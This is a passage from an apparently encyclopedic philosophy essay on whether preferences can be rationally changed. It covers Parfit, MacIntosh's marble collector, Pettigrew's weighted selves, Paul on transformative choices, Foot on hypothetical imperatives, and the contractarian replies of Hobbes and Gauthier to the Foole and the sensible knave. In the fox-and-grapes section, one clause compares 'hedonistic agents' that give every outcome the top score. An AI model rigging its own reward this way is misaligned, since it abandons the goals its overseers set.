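Piller also argues more generally that if rain would be useful to him, he has a reason to want rain. Suppose that wanting rain would be useful too, because it would make him look like a normal member of his community. He thinks this must also be a reason to want rain, since usefulness should still provide a reason when it belongs to the wanting. A sceptic can agree that it provides a reason but question whether it is a reason to want rain. The usefulness of rain gives Piller a reason to want rain, so by the same pattern the usefulness of wanting rain gives him a reason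 to want to want it, as Parfit says.

One possible answer is that the two are the same. According to *Reasons as Reasons for Preferences*, a reason to have a favourable attitude consists in a reason to prefer having it. If so, sceptics who admit that the victim has a reason to prefer wanting the mud must also admit that he has a reason to want it. But the view also applies to beliefs, so the diver's million dollars would be a reason to believe that her tank was full, which many philosophers find hard to accept. *Content-Related and Attitude-Related Reasons for Preferences* (2006) defends attitude-related reasons more cautiously. It examines arguments against such reasons for belief and maintains that these arguments don't apply to preferences.

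### Wanting things at will

Elijah Millgram argues against instrumentalism from the difficulty of desiring things at will. Shemmer (2005), in *Instrumentalism and Desiring at Will*, sets out the argument and replies to it. Instrumentalists think that a desire needs no support from other facts to give its owner reasons. Millgram argues that if desires needed no support, people could rationally desire anything at will. Since they can't, he concludes that instrumentalism is false.

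Millgram imagines a pill that produces desires, to test whether people can't desire at will only because of how the brain works. Suppose the diver, who can't afford a trip to the Red Sea, takes the pill in order to want gravel, which is cheap. She now feels a pull towards gravel, but she remembers why she took the pill and sees nothing good about having gravel. Millgram thinks that a desire is partly a matter of what a person thinks she has reason to do, so if the diver thinks it would be crazy to act on the pull, the pill hasn't given her a desire.

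Shemmer answers that it depends on whether the pill produced a real desire. If it did, the diver has a reason to get gravel, odd as that sounds. If it didn't, the pill failed, and no number of failed pills would show that nobody could ever form a desire at will. This seems right, because a convinced instrumentalist has no reason to agree that the diver must see something good about gravel before she can want it.

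The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker had replied differently, arguing that if people could change their taste for broccoli at will, they could also change their desire to eat it, so the obstacle is merely a fact about human beings. Shemmer thinks this concedes too much to Millgram. Someone who wants broccoli because it tastes good wants it partly as a means to the taste, and the example suggests, as Millgram argued, that a desire can change rationally only when something that supports it changes first.

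Shemmer instead accepts that instrumentalism allows desiring at will, and treats it as a kind of action. A person's existing desires determine which acts are rational for her, and they could determine in the same way which new desires are rational for her to form. This would help to explain why people don't acquire desires at random, since most new desires wouldn't help satisfy the ones they already have. But it doesn't explain the toxin puzzle, where you would get a million dollars for forming the new desire and still seem unable to form it.

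### Changing directly or by arrangement

MacIntosh thinks you could come to want the toxin. He admits that people find it strange to acquire a preference because having it is useful, when the thing preferred is neither a means to what they want nor a part of it. The obvious objection is that your present dislike of nausea would prevent you from acquiring the preference. He replies that your present preferences justify this dislike only if it is rational to keep them, which is the point in dispute.

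MacIntosh's reply shows at most that the change in preference would be rational. It doesn't show that seeing the benefit would automatically produce the change, as he believes, and his comparison with beliefs suggests that it wouldn't. A diver's belief about whether her tank is full responds to evidence about the tank, not to evidence that she would profit from believing it full. If preferences worked the same way, they would respond to what is attractive about drinking the toxin, and the prize doesn't make drinking it any more attractive. MacIntosh could say that preferences respond to more than beliefs do, but then he couldn't use beliefs to make the automatic change seem familiar.

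But he doesn't need the change to be automatic, since he can use pills, conditioning or a change of company instead. The sceptics can't object to these methods, because they change a person's preferences without giving her reasons for them.

Suppose the collector goes to the hypnotist and comes out wanting exactly 5 marbles. If Piller is right, the marbles he stood to gain were a reason to have that preference even before he made the appointment, and MacIntosh can use his test to judge the preference itself. If Parfit is right, they were only a reason to make the appointment. MacIntosh can then use his test to show which changes are worth making, but not to show that the resulting preferences are rational. An instrumentalist who agrees with Parfit about state-given reasons has no way to show that any final preference is rational. She can judge only what people do to keep or change their final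 preferences.

Even on the sceptics' view, Freeman and Peterdjones were wrong to agree that there is no instrumental motive for changing one's preferences. Making an appointment with a hypnotist is an act, and the collector has the same sort of reason for it as for any other act that gets him marbles. How useful this reason is depends on which methods are open to him. The owner of the marbles doesn't mind how the collector comes to want exactly 5, but the billionaire's contract forbids hypnotists and most other tricks. If the sceptics are right about what a prize can do, the billionaire will probably not have to pay the million dollars.

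## Which preferences should judge a change of preferences

The collector makes an appointment with a hypnotist to get marbles, which he wants at the time, but he will leave wanting something else. The argument for keeping one's preferences and MacIntosh's argument for sometimes changing them both rely on the assumption that only the preferences he has when he makes the appointment should count. It isn't obvious why his later preferences should count for nothing, since he will have to live with them.

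The original offer doesn't test this assumption, because the collector comes to want exactly 5 marbles and gets exactly 5. MacIntosh therefore adds a second case, in which the owner will hand over 5 marbles only if the collector comes to hate marbles. If the collector refuses, he gets none and still wants them. If he accepts, the owner will force 5 marbles on him, though by then he would rather have none.

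MacIntosh thinks the collector should accept, even though he will end up without what he then wants whichever option he chooses. When he chooses, he wants marbles, and 5 is more than none. His later disgust would count against accepting only if he already cared about it when he chose.

MacIntosh uses such cases to separate three things that a rational agent might be aiming at:

- getting what she wants now;
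- getting things that she will want when she gets them;
- getting things that she wants now and will still want when she gets them.

Another offer helps to tell these apart. Suppose somebody offers the collector a pill that will stop him wanting marbles, but no marbles. Without the pill, he will have none and want some. Suppose also that having 5 marbles and hating them would dissatisfy him as much as having none does now.

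| What the collector aims to get | 5 marbles, if he comes to hate them | The pill and no marbles |
|---|---|---|
| What he wants now | Accept | No reason to accept |
| What he will want when he gets it | No reason to accept | Accept |
| What he wants now and will still want then | No reason to accept | No reason to accept |

A person can have a reason to give up a preference in order to satisfy it only if her aim is to get what she wants now. So MacIntosh has to show that this is the right aim.

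### Wishes about what happens after one's death

His main argument concerns people who want things to happen after they die. A father buys life insurance so that his children won't be poor after his death. If he could rationally aim only at things he would still want when they came about, buying it would make no sense. He would have to want his children to have the money when he was dead, and also want to be there still wanting them to have it.

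He must already care whether his children will be all right after his death, even if he is buying peace of mind for the rest of his life. He has that peace of mind because he believes they will be all right.

MacIntosh concludes that satisfying a preference is different from benefiting the person who has it. Suppose a boy longs for his uncle's baseball cards and inherits them as an adult, when they no longer interest him. His childhood wish comes true but does him no good. Likewise, the father's wish can come true even though he is dead and can't benefit. Expected utility is consistent with this distinction because it depends on how much the agent wants each outcome when she chooses, not on whether she will still want it later.

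This is a good argument against requiring people to keep wanting whatever they aim at. But it doesn't show that later preferences count for nothing when the person is alive to have them. The collector will still be alive to hate the marbles, unlike the father, who will be dead and unable to regret the insurance.

MacIntosh also grants that some preferences include a condition about themselves. A collector might want marbles only as long as he enjoys them. In that case, he should turn down the second offer even if only his present preferences count.

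### Whether the same person gets the marbles

Another objection is that a person is her present preferences, so whoever leaves the hypnotist's office is somebody else. That wouldn't matter for goals that don't require the person to survive. MacIntosh imagines a man with a contagious disease who can save other people only by burning his body. He can rationally do it, although he won't exist to see them saved. But the collector wants to have marbles himself, and he can't have them if he no longer exists.

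MacIntosh answers, as he did about Gandhi becoming vengeful, that a person survives a change in what she wants if her old preferences gave her a reason for it. Unlike a thermostat, a person can change her own settings, and he thinks someone who never could would be damaged as a person.

But most changes in what people want don't come about through reasoning, and a thirteen-year-old who loses interest in model trains is still the same person. MacIntosh allows that people survive some irrational changes, and that where to draw the line is partly a matter of convention. This concession weakens his account of what makes someone the same person, but it helps him answer the objection, because it makes it even less plausible that every change of preferences ends a life.

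### Nagel on prudence

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that future reasons count in the present. If a woman will be in Italy next summer and will then have a reason to speak Italian, she has a reason to learn it now, even if she feels no desire to. As MacIntosh explains, Nagel thought the opposing view, that reasons come only from present desires, had absurd consequences. The woman might have no reason to prepare for something she knows she will want, and might even have a reason to start something now that she knows she will later have a reason to undo. Nagel thought people who ignore their future reasons treat their future selves as less real than their present ones.

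He also described someone who has a brief desire to eat a persimmon tomorrow, and he thought it plainly irrational to act on that desire. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) defends the view Nagel opposed, which is named after David Hume. A Humean can't disregard present desires about the future, because she needs them to explain why people save for their old age. The paper argues that the Humean view can account for both the saving and the persimmon case. The condition about enjoying marbles suggests one way to do this. Most people who want a persimmon tomorrow want it only if they still feel like eating one then. If they knew the feeling would pass, buying the persimmon wouldn't serve even their present desire.

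MacIntosh argues that a rational person can't always count her future preferences as if she had them now. Suppose a man would rather spend his money on films than save it for a house, but at fifty he will wish he had saved. If he treated both preferences as present ones, he would have to prefer films to the house and the house to films, and then neither choice could be best. In his later paper, MacIntosh says that preferences give a person reasons only while she has them. She should act on her old preferences until they change and then on the new ones, so she never has to act on both at once.

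On this view, future preferences can still affect what an agent should do now. She may want her later life to go well. She may also need to satisfy a later desire to do what she now wants to do, like a writer who packs a lunch at breakfast because she won't be able to work when she is hungry. In another of MacIntosh's examples, someone most wants a demanding career, would settle for an easier one, and likes the idea of temporary jobs least. She doesn't want children yet, but she foresees a desire for them that would probably ruin the demanding career, so she should plan around that desire by training for the easier one.

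These explanations cover most prudent people, since most people care what happens to them later. But they give a man no reason to save if he doesn't care about his old age and not saving won't harm his present plans. MacIntosh accepts this result, which Nagel found absurd. The film example doesn't settle the matter, because the man could save half his money, just as two friends who want to see different films can compromise without either having contradictory preferences.

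MacIntosh also argues against Nagel's own theory. Suppose reason always requires people to want as little harm as possible. If Gandhi can stop the empire from attacking only by coming to want revenge, he can best prevent harm by acquiring a desire to do harm. MacIntosh thinks Nagel's theory would then both require and forbid Gandhi to acquire this desire. Nagel could reply, as Parfit did about the robbery, that it is sometimes rational to make oneself irrational. That reply depends on distinguishing reasons to acquire a desire from reasons for the desire itself, a distinction MacIntosh's opponents already accept.

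### Acting on present aims

Parfit used the name "present-aim theory" for the view that a person has most reason to do whatever would best achieve her current aims. He compared it with the self-interest theory, on which she should care equally about every part of her own future. Someone who holds the self-interest theory thinks it matters a great deal who gets a benefit but not when it comes. Parfit asked why reasons should depend on who is acting if they don't depend on when they act.

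Nagel could accept this challenge because he thought other people's interests give us reasons too. The challenge is more awkward for someone who wants to defend prudence without altruism. MacIntosh notes that if reason did not distinguish between a person's present preferences, her future ones and everybody else's, the result would be utilitarianism, under which she should try to satisfy them all.

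Parfit thought that the best version of the present-aim theory would allow some aims to be irrational even if they survived careful reflection. Others judge by what the agent now wants. Strohmaier and Messerli describe Anne, who would rather travel than have a child but expects that she would prefer the settled life if she became a parent. Yoaav Isaacs holds that she should decide by her current beliefs and utilities, so she should keep travelling.

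Acting on present preferences can leave an agent worse off when they change back and forth. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives the example of someone who watches television during a coffee break. Before the break, she would rather watch one episode than none, and none rather than two, since two would leave her work unfinished. After one episode, she wants a second more than anything. After two, she wishes she had stopped at one. If she foresees all this and always acts on her present preferences, she won't turn the television on, even though at every point she would rather watch one episode than none.

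The paper argues that we can't show, by her own preferences, that her best plan is to watch one episode and then resist, because after the first episode she ranks watching two highest. When her preferences change, so does the standard for judging her plans. The paper suggests solving this problem by denying that preferences always set the standard. Perhaps getting her work done matters more to her throughout, and during the break her preferences misrepresent what she cares about.

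### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes a way to compromise between preferences at different times. He treats a person's past, present and future selves as members of a group, each of which assigns a utility to each option. He multiplies these utilities by weights that add up to 1, and argues that the person should choose the option with the highest total.

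One of his examples is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. At present she would find police work too restrictive. But studies suggest that police training makes people value conformity more, so she expects to like the job better once she has it. Her past and present selves give police work a utility of 2, and her future self as a police officer would give it 18. Conservation work gets 6 from every self, because it wouldn't change her. If w is the weight of her future self, police work comes out at

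2 × (1 − w) + 18w = 2 + 16w,

and conservation work at 6. The two are equal when w is 1/4. If her future self has a weight of 0.2, police work gets 5.2 and she should choose conservation. If the weight is 0.3, police work gets 6.8 and she should join the police.

So the weights need a justification. If Aneri's three selves had equal weights, she should join the police, since (2 + 2 + 18)/3 is about 7.3. Pettigrew rejects equal weights because they have an implication he finds intolerable. Suppose a person can either campaign against an oppressive society or learn to approve of it, and the numbers are the same as Aneri's. Equal weights imply that she should learn to approve, even though she could have made the society less oppressive.

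Pettigrew therefore gives more weight to selves whose values are close to the person's present ones. He supports this with Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman, a socialist who signs a document that will give his estates to the peasants when he inherits them. Fearing that he will lose his ideals, he arranges that only his wife can revoke the document, and she promises to refuse if he ever asks her to. Years later he does ask. People can normally release others from promises made to them, but Parfit thinks that she should refuse. Pettigrew takes this to show that the older man's different values weaken his connection to his younger self.

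This rule brings Pettigrew closer to the present-aim theory, because the more a change would alter what a person values, the less her later self counts. That protects someone who might otherwise sell out, but it also means that a cruel man who could become kind should give little weight to the kind man's values, unless something other than closeness affects the weights. Strohmaier and Messerli worry that concern about selling out brings moral considerations into a theory of how to choose means to one's ends. They also point out that people often can't accurately remember how they valued things in the past, which makes it hard to know what utilities to give their past selves.

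The weights help explain what is wrong with choosing something because "I'll be glad I did it." Pettigrew imagines a reader choosing between a spy thriller and a romance. The reader gets so absorbed in books that he will be glad to have read whichever he picks. His future gladness therefore supports both choices. At the moment he would much rather read the romance, so he should read that.

A follower of MacIntosh could still ask why Aneri should give her future self any weight if she doesn't now care what that self will value. Pettigrew compares her to someone deciding for a group, whose members could complain if the decider used only her own utilities. But a person who thinks future preferences give no present reasons has no grounds to accept the comparison.

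### Not knowing what one will want

To use Pettigrew's method, a person needs some idea of what her future selves will value. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices make this impossible. Her best-known example is having a first child. In Strohmaier and Messerli's account of her argument, a person can learn what being a parent is like only by becoming one, and becoming one may also change what she cares about most. So before she decides, she doesn't know how that life would feel or which preferences she would have.

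A woman deciding whether to become a parent could ask people who have children, but Paul thinks she can't learn from their answers in enough detail what it would be like for her. Paul also thinks an authentic choice requires imagining the outcome from the inside. She proposes that the woman decide by whether she wants to discover what life as a parent is like. Strohmaier and Messerli object that a person can know whether they want to discover this without imagining that life at all, so the choice wouldn't be authentic by Paul's own standard.

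Pettigrew treats the unknown utility as one more uncertainty. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate his approach by supposing that 40% of parents give parenthood a utility of 2 and the other 60% give it 4. If the person choosing is similar to them, the expected utility for her is

0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2.

This assumes that different people's numbers measure the same thing, which Isaacs disputes.

Sometimes a decision doesn't depend on what an unknown experience would be like. In a model by Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli, a woman gives a weight of 0.4 to whether her partner wants a child, 0.35 to money and 0.25 to how parenthood would feel, which is unknown. Her partner does want a child, and money favours neither option, so each gets half of the 0.35. Having a child therefore scores 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575 before counting how parenthood would feel. Even if that counted entirely against having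 a child, not having one would score at most 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425.

The present-aim theory avoids part of Paul's problem, because the woman doesn't need to know which preferences she will have as a parent. But if she now wants a life that feels good, she still has to estimate how parenthood would feel.

### Two choices with the same numbers

Economists usually represent a foreseen change of preferences as a decision tree, which gives the agent's options, probabilities and utilities at each stage. In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, Spohn argues that such trees leave out something a rational person needs to consider, so even someone who knew all the relevant probabilities and utilities might not know what to do.

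He describes two situations with the same decision tree. In both, the agent gives one option a utility of 1 and the other 0. She can either make sure she keeps this preference or leave it open to influence, in which case it has a 50% chance of reversing before she acts.

In one situation, an agent is looking at a travel agency's beautiful brochure late in the evening and wants a holiday that costs €3,000. She can commit now to booking it in the morning, or sleep on it and see whether she still wants it. In the other, she is about to walk down a street full of hawkers. She doesn't want to pay even €5 for their goods, but they may talk her into buying something if she listens. Spohn thinks she could sensibly sleep on the holiday but refuse to listen to the hawkers. Both situations have the same decision tree, so no rule that uses only the tree can recommend both choices.

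Spohn suggests that we also need to know whether she will be in a better or worse position to decide. She may trust her judgement more after a night's sleep than while she is captivated by the brochure, and less after a long sales pitch. He doesn't think there has to be an objective answer. Someone who is rarely excited about anything might reasonably trust her excitement more than her usual sober mood.

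Spohn's two cases are a problem for weighting selves by how close their values are. The preference reverses by exactly the same amount in both, so closeness alone can't give more weight to the woman who has slept than to the one who has listened to the hawkers. Pettigrew could also let the weights depend on how the change came about.

A defender of present preferences could say that the woman already distrusts brochures and hawkers, and that this distrust is one of the preferences she should act on now. That seems right for her, but it requires adding something to the tree, as Spohn says we must. This reply also wouldn't work for someone who trusted the brochure completely.

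### The fox and the grapes

If an agent's aim is to have its preferences satisfied, whatever they are, it should want what is easy to get. The collector should take the pill that stops him wanting marbles, since he will then be satisfied with none. For this reason, MacIntosh calls the aim of getting what one will want when one gets it "stoicist". An agent with this aim would do even better to want exactly what will happen anyway, much like the hedonistic agents described by Everitt and colleagues, which give every outcome the top score.

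In Aesop's fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable and used the story to discuss adaptive preferences, which change to fit what a person can get. Strictly speaking, the fox changes his belief about the grapes, but he could equally have lost his taste for them. Strohmaier and Messerli report that Elster considered such a change irrational when it just happens to someone, but thought it could be rational for people to shape their characters deliberately. The philosopher Donald Bruckner disagrees with Elster about the unintended changes.

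Suppose the fox has a choice between a ladder and a pill that would end his taste for grapes. If his goal is satisfaction and the pill is closer, he should take the pill. But it is strange to say that a fox wants grapes if he would be just as happy to stop wanting them. On MacIntosh's account, to prefer something is to be disposed to do what makes it more likely, and the pill makes it less likely that the fox will eat any grapes. If he always took the pill in such cases, that would be evidence only that he wanted to be content.

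This is why many philosophers think the satisfaction view misdescribes wanting. It fits some desires, since a smoker may be as glad to lose a craving as to have a cigarette. But the father who buys life insurance wouldn't see a pill that stopped him caring about his children as another way of getting what he wants.

The fox can still have an instrumental reason to stop longing for grapes he can never reach, if the longing spoils something else he wants, such as a quiet afternoon. Losing his taste for the grapes doesn't make him any less likely to get them. MacIntosh gives the example of someone who loves collecting peaches, but peaches become extinct and his collection rots. Wanting peaches can no longer help him get them, so he may take up philosophy instead.

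If there may be a ladder nearby, however, losing his taste for grapes could stop him from getting them. Someone living under an oppressive regime is often in this position. Her campaigning may have only a small chance of success, but if she came to approve of the regime, she would stop campaigning.

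## How moral evaluation differs from instrumental evaluation

Peterdjones denied that usefulness was the ultimate way of evaluating things, and gave the design of better gas chambers as an example. An engineer who doubles the capacity of a gas chamber has improved it, judged by the aims of the people who ordered it. He has also done something monstrous, and his competence makes it worse, since fewer people would have died if he had botched the job.

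Freeman asked how Peterdjones had reached this verdict. He pointed out that methods of execution have become less cruel over the centuries, and that if a state is going to behead people anyway, it seems compassionate to replace an axe that may need several strokes with a guillotine. Another commenter answered that Peterdjones surely meant gas chambers for killing large numbers of people, which is obviously right. Freeman's question still shows that efficiency alone doesn't settle the moral verdict, since it can spare a condemned man pain, as with the guillotine, or help a regime murder more people, as with the gas chamber.

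Someone who evaluates the gas chamber instrumentally takes the regime's aim as given and judges how well the machine serves it. They can also criticise the aim, but only by appealing to something else the regime wants, such as trains for its army. Someone who evaluates the gas chamber morally can condemn the aim itself, whatever else the regime wants.

Moral demands also differ from instrumental ones in that they persist when someone stops wanting the end. If the engineer wants only to please the regime, and the regime gives up its plan, he no longer has an instrumental reason to finish his drawings. But the moral demand to stop drawing applies even if he stops caring about the victims or never cared about them.

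Peterdjones also said that people can investigate whether a useful thing is good, whereas it is trivially true that a useful thing is useful. G. E. Moore made this form of argument famous in 1903. It shows that "useful" and "good" differ in meaning, but usefulness and goodness could still be the same thing, just as people had to investigate to learn that water is H₂O. Moral rules could therefore turn out to be rules for getting what one wants.

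### Hypothetical and categorical imperatives

The two kinds of demand are usually called hypothetical and categorical imperatives, names Immanuel Kant gave them in the eighteenth century. Foot quotes his definitions in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972). A hypothetical imperative presents an action as a means to something a person wants or might want, while a categorical imperative presents it as necessary in itself, regardless of any other end. "You should book a place on the boat" is hypothetical because it depends on the diver wanting to dive. "You should not kill people for money" is categorical because it applies to a hired killer whatever he wants.

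Foot illustrates the difference with advice to a traveller. If we tell a man to take a certain train because we think he is going home, and then learn he is going somewhere else, we will probably have to take the advice back. But if we tell him he ought to keep a promise, and he replies that keeping it will get him nothing, we don't take back what we said.

A hypothetical imperative can apply to someone even when she doesn't feel like following it. Foot says that someone who wants to be a respectable philosopher should get up in the morning and work even when the thought of being one doesn't appeal to her, because she still has that long-term aim. So to test whether a demand is categorical, we have to ask whether it would still apply to someone if complying served none of her aims.

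Kant also classed advice about a person's own happiness as hypothetical, since he thought that everyone necessarily wants to be happy. Foot keeps this classification without endorsing his claim about what everyone wants. So if moral rules bound people only because following them benefited them, those rules would be hypothetical imperatives too, even if everyone benefited.

### Foot's comparison with etiquette

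When Kant's followers call moral demands categorical, they usually mean that these demands give every rational person a reason to comply. Foot argued in 1972 that nobody had shown that they do.

Rules of etiquette also apply to people regardless of what they want. The rule that an invitation written in the third person should be answered in the third person applies even to someone who thinks it is nonsense. A club secretary who has told a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room won't withdraw the remark on learning that the member is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care what the club thinks of him.

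Yet few people believe that the rule about invitations gives someone who cares nothing for etiquette a reason to follow it. A rule can therefore apply to everybody without giving everybody a reason to follow it. If moral rules do give everybody such a reason, something other than their applying to everybody must explain why.

Foot couldn't find a reason to obey morality that applies to everyone, whatever their purposes. She wrote that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". He need not be irrational either, since in her view people act irrationally when they defeat their own purposes, and a villain may be very efficient at achieving his. She suspected that morality feels inescapable mainly because parents and teachers are so strict about it. Someone can feel that she has to do her duty when nothing compels her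 and she faces no penalty, just as she can feel that she is falling when she isn't moving downward.

Foot's argument requires only that morality and etiquette both apply to people regardless of what they want, which is the feature that was supposed to set morality apart. Her argument is unaffected even if morality matters far more than etiquette.

Foot's argument applies to changing one's own preferences. Suppose a man has never cared about other people's suffering. Foot accepts that, morally speaking, he ought to care, but she denies that this by itself gives him a reason to start. On this view, Peterdjones was right that people can condemn a preference on moral grounds. But Freeman could not see what motive someone would have for changing a preference, and moral condemnation may not give the man one.

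Foot didn't think her view endangered morality. Kant believed that people act for their own pleasure except when they act from duty, and she thought this was false. A charitable person wants other people to be well, and needs no command to help them. She observed that the citizens of Leningrad had only one another's devotion to the city to rely on during the siege, and they weren't troubled by the thought that this devotion might have been lacking. She suggested that perhaps good people should think of themselves as volunteers fighting for liberty and justice. That may reassure people who already care about liberty and justice, but it gives them nothing to say to a man who doesn't, beyond calling him a villain.

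### Foot's changes of mind

Foot reversed her position on this question twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) says that she argued in 1959 that everyone has a reason to be just because people need the virtues much as they need sound limbs. She later cited the "tight corner" as a reason for giving up this view. Even if a just character usually benefits its owner, a just person may face a situation where one just act will ruin her.

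Voorhoeve (2009), in *The Grammar of Goodness*, records a 2002 conversation in which Foot explained her second reversal. She said that news of the concentration camps had drawn her to moral philosophy in 1945, because she couldn't believe that an argument with a Nazi was merely a clash of attitudes. Her 1972 view had allowed her to call the Nazi wicked, but not to insist that he had a reason to stop. Then her friend Warren Quinn asked why anyone should value being rational if a perfectly rational person could behave despicably. Foot concluded that philosophers should have rejected any account of rationality under which moral conduct did not count as rational, instead of first settling what rationality was and then trying to show that moral conduct met the standard.

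She applied this to a farm boy from the Sudetenland who let the Nazis execute him rather than serve in the SS. He may have wanted very much to live. She thought that if a theory implies his choice was irrational, we should give up the theory.

Voorhoeve objected that Quinn's question has an easy answer: being good at getting what she cares about matters to a person because she cares about those things. Foot replied with the case of a young smoker who doesn't mind getting lung cancer in twenty years. Most people would call him silly even if he is consistent. Once they admit that he has a reason he doesn't care about, they need to explain why a cruel man has no such reason to be kind. In her view, people need justice and charity as well as prudence to live a human life, so a person who lacks any of them has a defect in practical rationality.

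This is a good argument against Foot's own position in 1972, that self-interest gives people reasons regardless of what they want and morality doesn't. It has less force against MacIntosh, who accepts that a man who doesn't care about his old age may have no reason to save for it. He would say the same about the smoker. To persuade MacIntosh, Foot would have to show that the smoker has a reason, and calling the smoker silly doesn't show that.

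### Hobbes and the Foole

If moral conduct always served a person's own ends, even MacIntosh would have to agree that everyone has a reason for it. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes tried to show that keeping agreements, which he took to be the whole of justice, does serve a person's own ends. His opponent, the Foole, says in his heart that there is no justice. The Foole doesn't deny that people make agreements, or that others call it unjust to break them. But he thinks each person has to look after himself, so he sees nothing unreasonable in breaking an agreement for gain, especially if it would win him a kingdom and he would no longer need to fear anyone.

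Hobbes first sets aside agreements in which neither side can count on the other, since he thinks these don't bind anyone. The dispute concerns cases where the other party has already done his share, or where some power can make both perform. He argues that if a man does something he should expect to destroy him, a lucky accident may save him, but it doesn't make his choice reasonable. Without government, he adds, nobody can survive by his own strength, so everyone needs allies. A man who declares that he thinks it reasonable to cheat his allies can join them only if they misjudge him, and he can't reasonably rely on their mistakes for his survival.

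This argument works well against someone who announces his principles. The Foole sometimes states his aloud, but he could learn to keep quiet, and then his allies' mistakes would be much easier to predict.

Hobbes also distinguishes a just man from one who is merely guiltless. The guiltless man keeps his agreements, but he may do so out of fear. The just man thinks it beneath him to owe his comfort to fraud. Hobbes's argument against the Foole gives people a reason to act as the just man does, but not obviously a reason to become like him.

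### Gauthier's derivation

Gauthier tried to supply that reason. He is a contractarian, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as someone who thinks moral norms get their force from mutual agreement. In a Tanner lecture, he contrasted his project with that of John Rawls, who used principles of rational choice to work out a theory of justice. Gauthier wanted moral theory to be part of the theory of rational choice, so that a full account of how a rational person chooses would include moral principles.

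*Morals by Agreement* starts from the assumption that a rational person tries to satisfy her own preferences as far as possible. Gauthier points out that when everyone does this directly, they often end up worse off than they need to be, like the two divers who each skip the servicing. So rational people have a reason to agree on limits to how they pursue their own interests, provided that the others accept those limits too. Gauthier identifies morality with the limits they would all agree to.

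He also proposed a rule for what they would agree to. Suppose that one neighbour owns a boat, with which she can earn 20 a week alone, and another owns a compressor for filling air tanks, with which he can earn nothing alone. Together they can earn 100. The most she could ask for is 100, because he would then be no worse off than before. The most he could ask for is 80, because she can earn 20 without him. Each has to give up part of this claim, and Gauthier measures the concession as

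(most she could claim − what she gets) ÷ (most she could claim − what she would have without a deal).

He argued that rational bargainers will choose the division that makes the largest of these concessions as small as possible. If she gets 60 and he gets 40, her concession is (100 − 60) ÷ (100 − 20) = 0.5, and his is (80 − 40) ÷ (80 − 0) = 0.5. Any other division would make one of their concessions larger than 0.5.

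The result depends on what each would have without a deal. If he threatened to sink her boat, her earnings without a deal would fall to 0, and equal concessions would give them 50 each. Gauthier rules this out by requiring that nobody's starting position come from making others worse off. He thought a rational person has no reason to honour a bargain if the other side got its terms by force.

Gauthier still has to show that a rational person will keep the bargain when she would gain by breaking it. He relies on constrained maximization, a disposition that benefits those who have it when others can recognize it well enough. Parfit (2001) asks how an act can be rational in self-interested terms if the agent knows that it will be worse for her. He made the same objection about the father who takes the drug. If he is right, Gauthier has shown only that people have a reason to become moral, not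 that moral acts are rational. That would still be a reason to change one's preferences, which is all that Freeman and Peterdjones were arguing about.

### The sensible knave

In 1751 David Hume described an opponent more careful than the Foole. His "sensible knave" agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule. He keeps his promises, pays his debts and has a good reputation. But he occasionally cheats, when doing so will make him richer without noticeably harming society.

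Hobbes's reply doesn't apply to the knave, who keeps his views to himself and takes few risks. Gauthier's reply is better, because people who can see that the knave is always looking for safe opportunities to steal will exclude him from bargains that would have been worth more to him than his occasional thefts.

But a knave whose dishonesty nobody can detect loses nothing by his policy. Gauthier's defenders can reply that few people are as good at lying as they think, and that a knave who overrates himself may lose everything. Hume made much the same point, and added that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation often give in to temptation and get caught. These risks give most people a good reason not to be knaves, but they give no reason to the few who really are that skilful and know it, even though those few are as obliged to be honest as anyone else.

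Hume's other answer was that an honest person values her integrity and peace of mind more than anything she could gain by cheating. He admitted that he could say little to convince someone who felt no reluctance to cheat. Integrity gives the honest person a reason not to cheat because she already cares about it, just as Foot's volunteers have a reason to fight for liberty because they care about liberty.

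Gauthier had described the difficulty nineteen years before his book, in a paper called *Morality and Advantage*. The paper examines the thesis that morality is a system of principles that benefits everyone if everyone follows it, although following it requires some people to do things that are bad for them. Gauthier criticised the philosopher Kurt Baier for thinking that this answers the question "why should we be moral?" for each of us individually, when it answers it only for all of us together. The knave can agree that everybody is better off in an honest society, since he lives in one and profits from it.

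### People with nothing to offer

Gauthier's neighbours bargain because each can give the other something. Suppose a third neighbour has no boat, no compressor and no skills, and the other two would earn as much without him. The most he could claim from a bargain is what he already has, so his share of the gains is zero. If he is too weak to cause trouble, he can't improve his position that way either.

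Hobbes knew that his argument needed people to be roughly equal. One of his laws of nature is that everyone should acknowledge others as equals. He thought that people were in fact equal, but added that even if they weren't, those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. This gives the strong a reason to treat someone as an equal only if his refusal to make peace would be dangerous. Moehler, who defends a theory of this kind, openly states that the Hobbesian tradition starts from individuals who are naturally equal enough to threaten one another.

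Animals, infants and people with severe disabilities can't threaten anyone, and people who haven't been born yet can't help or harm us. Gauthier accepted that animals and some people disabled from birth fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage.

Gauthier's defenders can argue that his theory protects some people who can't contribute now. Infants grow up, and any healthy adult might become disabled, so rational people would want an arrangement that looks after both. That doesn't help someone who will never be able to contribute. Her parents may insist on protection for her in any bargain they make, but then her protection depends on their love for her, and Gauthier had hoped to do without such feelings. Margaret Moore describes his starting point as a person who takes no interest in the interests of those she deals with.

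The objection fully applies to the gas chamber. A regime that has disarmed a minority and wants only to be rid of it gains nothing by bargaining with it. Gauthier's rule against making others worse off does prohibit the murders, but he defends that rule as one that people accept in order to cooperate, and the regime doesn't want to cooperate with its victims. The regime may have other reasons to stop, such as fear of foreign armies, but nobody thinks the murders would be permissible if it had none.

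Gauthier could answer that he has found the part of morality that reason supports, and that the rest is sympathy. This is consistent, but it gives up the claim to have explained moral evaluation in terms of advantage. The prohibition on murdering the defenceless, which most people would regard as central to morality, would then be a matter of sympathy.

### Prichard's objection

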